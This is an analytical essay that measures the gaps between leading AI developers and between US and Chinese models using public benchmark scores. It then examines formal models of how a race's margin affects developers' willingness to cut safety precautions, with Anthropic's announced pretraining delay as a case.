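Both arguments give good reason to doubt that the first competitor to finish will dominate the others. The four years of American nuclear monopoly support them, since even a supposedly all-or-nothing weapon gave the United States limited power while it had only a few bombs. But whether a lead is decisive is a separate question from how long it lasts.

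Stealth is also a poor example of a technology in which rivals are only slightly behind. No rival had a comparable aircraft for decades, although Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999 and could examine the wreckage. A gradual improvement can also have an abrupt effect once it crosses a threshold, such as when radar detects an aircraft too late for defenders to respond. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to figures Brow quotes, F-117s flew 2 per cent of the attack missions and struck nearly 40 per cent of the strategic targets. Iraq was a much weaker opponent than the Soviet Union, so these figures don't show how well stealth would have worked against a competitor of similar strength to the United States.

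Alexander's objection does expose a bias in the historical sample. Historians can date a first explosion or a first orbit, but not the moment when a country "had" electricity, so lists of races leave out most gradual technologies. We can still measure a lead in such a technology, even without a finish line, by choosing a level of performance and timing how long after the leader the runner-up reaches it. The lead may vary with the level chosen, as it did for rockets. Alexander's own two-year gap between AI developers is a lead of this kind.

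## How far apart are AI developers now?

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level at the front of AI development. Google was about two months behind in October. From 2023 to 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. All these figures come from public tests of released models, and different tests can give quite different results.

### Turning scores into months

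For a technology that improves gradually, we can measure a follower's lag as the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The best American models scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Moonshot therefore lagged American developers by 153 days, or about five months.

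No American model scored exactly 151.6, because we see progress only when a company releases a model. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to deal with this. We can match the follower's model to the leader's next model above it, as in the calculation just given, match it to one below it, or fit smooth lines to the scores. Matching Kimi K2.6 to GPT-5, which scored below it, gives a lag of more than eight months instead of five.

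scaling01 prefers smooth lines. A rough version is to divide the gap in points by the speed of the frontier, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. On 20 April the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, which is 5.3 months of progress.

Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The lag calculated from points jumped to 6.6 months, while the lag calculated from dates grew by three days. Neither is wrong, because the gap in points changes as soon as the leader advances, while the lag in dates measures only how long the follower took to reach a level the leader had already passed.

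The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to about nine months of progress at the usual rate. Much of that uncertainty probably affects every model in the same way, so the gaps between models are likely more precise than the individual scores.

### What 39 rating points mean

The most widely quoted comparison between the United States and China comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It uses ratings from Arena, where people see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, by 39 points (1,503 to 1,464), according to The Next Web (2026).

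Ratings of this kind come from chess. If one model is d points ahead of another, its predicted chance of winning a vote between them is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 39, the American model has a 56 per cent chance of winning a comparison. A user comparing the two models would need about 300 votes to be reasonably confident that the American model was better. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, so the best American model would have won at least 85 per cent of the time.

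The Next Web also describes the 39-point gap as 2.7 per cent, but that percentage has no real meaning because Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any predicted vote. The gap would then be 1.6 per cent.

Two models may differ substantially in ability even if the win rate between them is near 50 per cent. If most requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, voters will choose between them on style. A laboratory that cares about the hardest problems could still find one much more useful.

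### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, an average of several tests run by the company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. On 17 November Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The same two models top Epoch AI's index, where they are roughly tied, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

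The previous generation of models was just as close. In the ECI scores for 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Google trails by three points, which is 2.6 months of progress at 14 points a year. But the top score rose by about ten points between late April and late October 2026, or roughly 19 a year. At that rate, three points take less than two months. The release dates imply an even shorter lag. OpenAI passed 166 with GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, and Google reached 166 about six weeks later with Argon, released to the public on 13 October.

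Gaps this small can change without any new release. Soon after GPT-6 Astra's release, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported ECI scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. By late October, the same models' scores were 169 and 166. Astra's three-point rise was as large as the gap between OpenAI and Google.

The measured lead also depends on the mix of tests. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59. By September it had revised its index to include harder tests, and the two models scored 50 and 47. Fable 5's lead over Sol therefore grew from one point to three.

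### The United States and China

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The best Chinese model's lag behind the American frontier varied from four to 14 months and averaged seven.

Chinese developers' lag behind American ones grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, then drops suddenly. The longest lags therefore come just before China passes an American record, and these are lead times in the strict sense.

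| American model | Release | First Chinese model to beat it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 months |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, and the other two come from the scores it published in May 2026. In those scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the first Chinese model to beat o3. The lead time has fallen since GPT-4, but most of the fall happened before 2026, and three levels aren't enough to establish a trend.

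The lag was much shorter on the Artificial Analysis index in summer 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it scored 57, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had taken first place on 9 June with a lead of four points, so the highest score before that date was about 56. Moonshot was therefore about five weeks behind the American frontier, measured by when each model passed that earlier high score.

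The gap had widened by the September version of the index, in which the two leading American models scored 53, while Kimi K3 and its closest Chinese rival, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored somewhere between 42 and 47. American companies had released better models in the meantime, and the revised tests may have suited the Chinese models less well. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* leaves open whether a Chinese laboratory will take first place on a major ranking and hold it for long.

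With Anthropic and OpenAI almost tied, nearly all of the distance to China is distance behind several American companies at once.

### Open and closed models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

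Epoch AI's four-month figure depends on a generous rule that counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed model is clearly better after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. For the same models over the same five months, the average lag is six months if an open model must have the higher score to count, and almost seven months if the average gap of 8 points is converted to time at 14 points a year.

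Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The lag also seems to be longer in some fields than in general ability. Mantell and Stewart report that in October GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, between GPT-5.4 (released in March) and GPT-5.5 (released in April). They put the lag at six to seven months, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

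Comparing open and closed models adds little to the comparison between countries. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so the two lags mostly measure the same thing. We can't learn much from either about how publishing the weights affects a developer's progress.

### How many competitors, and who has led?

The number of serious competitors, N, depends on how far behind a developer can be and still count. In October 2026, three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had models within three points of the top of Epoch AI's index. A looser standard adds Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot, which were among the six laboratories with models above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in July. There is a good case for including Z.ai too. A reasonable value for N is therefore three for a race decided within a few months, and six or seven for a longer one.

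Only two laboratories had passed 50 in early June. Six weeks later, six had, because companies that were already competing released new models. A count on a single date can therefore be misleading.

First place has changed hands about ten times since 2023. The table lists each change that appears in Epoch AI's published scores, but not the times a company beat its own record. The scores come from several editions of the index, so small differences between rows may not be reliable.

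| Date | New leader | Developer | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 137 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 145 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
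| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 164 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 166 |

GPT-4 stayed in front for more than a year. Since June 2024, companies have held first place for an average of three months. Some of the changes in first place are within the margin of error. Between December 2025 and March 2026 the lead changed three times, and each new leader was ahead by about a point or less. The last change counts only if we include the expensive Pro version of GPT-5.4, because the standard version scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

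Frequent changes of leader may reflect release schedules more than research. Suppose two laboratories are always level in their research and both advance by 14 points a year. Each releases a model every four months, and their releases are staggered by two months. Every release then takes first place by 2.3 points, and the lead changes hands six times a year even though neither laboratory's research is ever ahead. The gaps between the leading American companies are about this size, so we can't rule out that the companies are level.

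Release timing doesn't explain Google's position in October, though. Argon was newer than GPT-6 Astra and still scored three points less.

### Reaching the same result together

The timing of results, like scores, is evidence of how close developers are. If two companies independently achieve the same difficult result at about the same time, they probably have similar abilities, whatever their rankings.

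On 5 December 2026 the two leading companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. This is valuable evidence about the gap between them because public rankings don't cover these models and neither company could have tuned its model to the answer in advance.

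It doesn't give us a lead time, however, because companies that publish together appear to finish together, even if one made its discovery months earlier. We also can't easily judge how similar the two discoveries were without knowing the methods.

Even truly simultaneous results would be only moderate evidence of a close race. If the lead between two companies follows an exponential distribution with an average of two months, they will finish within a month of each other 39 per cent of the time. If the average is a year, they will still do so 8 per cent of the time. Seeing one such close finish therefore raises the odds of the shorter average relative to the longer one about fivefold. The increase is smaller if people notice close finishes and ignore results that only one company achieved.

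Launch dates are weak evidence that developers are close, because companies can time a launch to spoil a rival's publicity. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In July, SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all released major models within nine days. The two February models' scores on Epoch AI's index, 155.9 and 155.3 respectively, are better evidence because such a small gap is much harder to arrange.

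### What public scores leave out

The most capable models may not be public. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its index includes only models with enough public results. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes how a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Google gave Argon to some partners 13 days before the public release.

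A delay of two or three months between finishing a model and releasing it would be as long as the measured gap between Google and the leaders. Equal delays would cancel out, but if one company waits much longer than the others, the public ranking could have the wrong company in front.

Tests also become less useful for comparing developers when the best models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which covers cybersecurity. Even a rival that was far better at mathematics could beat Astra by at most two percentage points on that FrontierMath tier. The gap would be small because of the test's maximum score, not because the technology had reached a limit.

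Rankings also differ by task. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. On a test of reasoning about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that Astra got every detail right in 33 per cent of tasks and Fable 5.1 in 26 per cent. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on their test of 11 economically valuable fields but thought it was bad at software engineering.

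Price can reverse a ranking or break a tie. In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40 per cent of the cost, so a customer with a fixed budget could have done considerably more work with Astra. According to O'Shei, Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its leading score in November.

The largest disagreement comes from tests of real work. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In November Hong found that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which also averaged 65 per cent. The two newer models are roughly tied on the ECI.

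The 17-point difference is large and suggests that Anthropic has a real advantage on open-ended work, despite the tie on the index. But the October evaluation had only 11 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, so a couple of lucky or unlucky attempts could move an average by several points.

The lag was also short. The best models in October scored 65 per cent, so Anthropic had passed that level less than a month earlier. A single release can open a wide gap in scores, so the time OpenAI takes to reach 82 per cent will be a better measure of Anthropic's lead.

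### Is there a finish line?

Scott Alexander's objection that most technologies aren't races applies to AI because there is no agreed finish line. Companies often say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But AI gains abilities at different times, and it can be superhuman at one task while failing at another that most people find easy.

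People already disagree about whether anyone has won. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman, one of the company's leaders, said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space. Two months later, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged" AGI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). If winning means reaching AGI, each company can choose a definition of AGI under which it has won.

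We could measure a lead time with a more specific milestone, one that outsiders can date and that matters once somebody achieves it. These requirements often conflict. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20 per cent of games and the best people about 85 per cent. We could easily record which company first passes 85 per cent, but it would have little practical importance.

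Epoch AI's work tasks are more useful because a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. This has already happened for one task, making basic charts. Each task has its own finish line, so a company's lead could be a week for one kind of work and a year for another. An employer would care about the first model to pass nearly every task in a job, because until then a person still has to check and correct the results.

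Breaking a widely used form of cryptography would be important and easy to verify. But the first developer to do it would have good reasons to keep quiet, as the British agency that invented RSA encryption did for 24 years. Even when companies announce such a discovery, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December, outsiders may not learn who was first.

Automating AI research is probably the milestone that would matter most to the rest of the race, because it could change the speed of everything that follows. It is also the hardest to put a date on, because companies will approach it gradually and mostly in private. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted, but an intern is a long way from a system that can replace every researcher. One workable definition is the date when a company's research first goes ten times as fast as its human staff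 could manage alone. Only that company would have the data to tell when this happened, and its rivals might find out only from the models it released afterwards.

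## Does a smaller lead make competitors take more risk?

In the best-known model of a race to build a dangerous technology, a smaller lead makes the winner take more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several competitors trying to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, extra competitors usually make a disaster more likely, but this result depends heavily on the paper's assumptions about how capability varies.

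### Trading safety for speed

Each competitor in the model has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ. Each competitor then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the competitor with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

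A working AI is worth 1 to the competitor that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the degree of enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Competitors don't mind who wins when e is 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader's capability is greater than the runner-up's by a margin d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which gives it a working AI with probability s − d. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. It will therefore cut its safety and overtake if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s is greater than d/e. The safest choice that keeps the leader in front is

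leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and d/e

Once the runner-up would rather lose than give up enough safety to win, the leader has no reason to be less careful. Competitors further back would have to give up even more safety to win.

With e = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. With e = 0.5, it can double its safety level to 0.6.

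One unit of margin is the advantage a competitor would gain by abandoning every precaution. If abandoning them would save a laboratory four months, a two-month lead is a margin of about 0.5. If it would save only one month, the same lead is a margin of 2, which is enough for complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues derive the same rule. When µ is no larger than e, the margin never exceeds e, so the average safety level is the expected margin divided by e. For a uniform distribution, the expected margin is µ/(N + 1). The average risk is therefore 1 − µ/(e(N + 1)), which matches their paper. When µ = e = 1, the risk is N/(N + 1), or 67 per cent for two competitors, 83 per cent for five and 91 per cent for ten.

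### Other distributions of capability

The rule for the leader's safety depends only on the margin, so we can use it with any distribution. If capability is exponential, the margin has the same exponential distribution for every N. With a mean of 0.5 and e = 1, the average risk is

risk = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − exp(−2)) = 57%

where exp is the exponential function. The second competitor and the hundredth face the same danger.

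Suppose capabilities follow a power law with α = 2 and the runner-up's capability is y. The leader's margin exceeds d with probability (y/(y + d))². With e = 1, the average risk over all possible margins is 1/(1 + y). Adding competitors raises the runner-up's capability, so the risk falls.

The table gives the average risk of disaster with e = 1. All four distributions have a mean of 0.5, and the normal has the same standard deviation as the uniform.

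| Distribution of capability | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 67% | 83% | 91% | 99% |
| Normal | 68% | 81% | 84% | 90% |
| Exponential | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 75% | 67% | 60% | 34% |

With two competitors, the power law is more dangerous than the uniform distribution, even though the expected margin is one third in both cases. Much of the power law's average comes from a few leaders with very large margins, and any margin beyond what they need for complete safety doesn't reduce the risk further.

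The direction of the effect depends on the run-out distance, as it did for the expected margin. If that distance shrinks as capability rises, each new competitor makes a narrow margin more likely and raises the risk. If it grows, each new competitor lowers the risk. So when capabilities are public, more competitors mean more danger only under some assumed distributions, not because of competition alone.

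The spread of capability also has a large effect on the risk. In the exponential case, reducing the mean from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the risk from 57 to 90 per cent for any number of competitors, and increasing it to 2 lowers the risk to 21 per cent.

### Hidden capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues also consider competitors who don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/N. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a competitor's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the competitor would have won anyway, which has probability 1/N. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(eN), so competitors choose that level, or s = 1 if µ/(eN) is greater than 1. With µ = e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two competitors and 80 per cent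 for five.

This result also depends on how capability is distributed. If capability is exponential with a mean of 0.5 and e = 1, the same calculation gives a risk of 50 per cent for any number of competitors.

In a third version, each competitor knows only its own capability, and more capable competitors choose more safety because they expect to win anyway. With µ = e = 1, the average risk is the same as when capabilities are public, but the two cases differ when capability varies more. With two competitors, e = 1 and capabilities from 0 to 4, the risk is zero if nobody knows either capability, 8 per cent if each knows its own, and 23 per cent if everyone knows both.

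Public capabilities are more dangerous in this example because the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind. With private capabilities, the winner is careless only if its own capability is low, which requires every competitor's capability to be low. Extra competitors make that less likely, so they can reduce the danger even when capabilities are uniformly distributed. With e = 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two competitors to 1.3 per cent with five.

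### When the leader can still lose

In this model, the highest score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is g higher than the other's, then

its chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × g))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10, and almost always if m is 100. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and d/e, as before.

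Luck makes it less worthwhile to cut safety. If two states are level, a state that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by only mε/4. Each state weighs this gain against the extra risk and chooses a safety level equal to the smaller of 2/(me) and 1. With e = 1, two level states will be completely safe if m is 2 or less. Without luck, they would abandon all precautions and disaster would be certain.

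Solving the model numerically for public capabilities and e = 1 shows how much the lead matters at different levels of decisiveness.

| Decisiveness, m | Risk if the states are level | Risk if one is 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 80% | 58% |
| No luck | 100% | 50% |

A larger lead reduces the risk in every row, but by less when luck matters more. Luck can even make a race with a clear leader more dangerous. When m is 10, the trailing state chooses a safety level of only 0.13 and still wins a fifth of the time.

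Luck also affects whether secrecy is safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut their precautions if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. They expect m to be low early in research, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end, so openness about capabilities would be safer at first and more dangerous later.

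They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated his country's missile production, hoping the United States would give up. The United States couldn't check his claims, so it built missiles faster, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. By contrast, most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and have not tried to catch up. These cases fit the model only loosely, because building more missiles isn't the same as taking less care over each one.

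A losing state can also cause a disaster if it tests the technology before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes the race more dangerous, partly because each state gets only some of the benefit of its own caution.

A wide gap may not be safe if the states are bitter enemies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before catching up if the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Stafford and co-authors finds that a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. One plausible reason is that a state with little hope of winning safely has less to lose by taking risks.

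### Deciding when to stop

These models treat safety as a single choice, but companies can also decide during the race how far to go. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies that start with equal technology and advance at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. A disaster can happen only while at least one of them is still advancing. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

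In one model of a technology race, a company gains proportionally more from continuing when its rival is close behind than when its rival is far back. In one example, the companies compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. With one set of values, a company whose rival never advanced would stop after 1.9 units of time. Two companies that are tied can both continue until 3.5, when the danger per unit of time is nearly twice as high as at 1.9.

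Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the companies see each other's decisions immediately, only two outcomes are possible. Either both companies stop together at the latest date the model allows, or they stop at different times and even the leader stops before that date. The frontier is therefore less advanced and less dangerous when the race ends with a gap. But the gap arises because one company chose to stop first, so we can't infer from this what would happen if one company had started ahead.

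Stopping is harder for a company when its rival would be slow to find out. The company loses ground until the rival notices, and if that takes long enough, both may keep going until there is a disaster. They may also keep going if neither trusts the other to respond sensibly. Information about whether a rival has stopped can therefore make a close race safer, even if information about the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. Finding out faster can occasionally backfire, because each company may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

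### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects.

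Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level, so six weeks was also longer than any lead Anthropic had that public tests could detect. If Anthropic had no lead, the model without luck would predict that it takes no precautions.

Anthropic may have delayed because it had a larger lead in private than in public, or because it did not expect six weeks to decide the race. A company may also gain from being careful. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices attract staff, which encourages competitors to adopt them too. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley adds that OpenAI had also slowed down because of safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic might not have lost much ground by delaying.

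Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. The announcement alone doesn't settle this, although a false claim would be risky because an employee could expose it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Anthropic's six-week delay to have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The group's model gives a median effect of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is much shorter than the delay largely because Anthropic is delaying only one training run and continuing its research.

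Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same group's takeoff model, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay, which happens only once, because the wait applies to every new model.

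The delay may have achieved more than an estimate of two to three days implies, because Anthropic wanted to make the next model safer and the estimate measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate also suggests that Anthropic may have lost much less than six weeks of its lead, because it can use what it learns during the delay once training begins.
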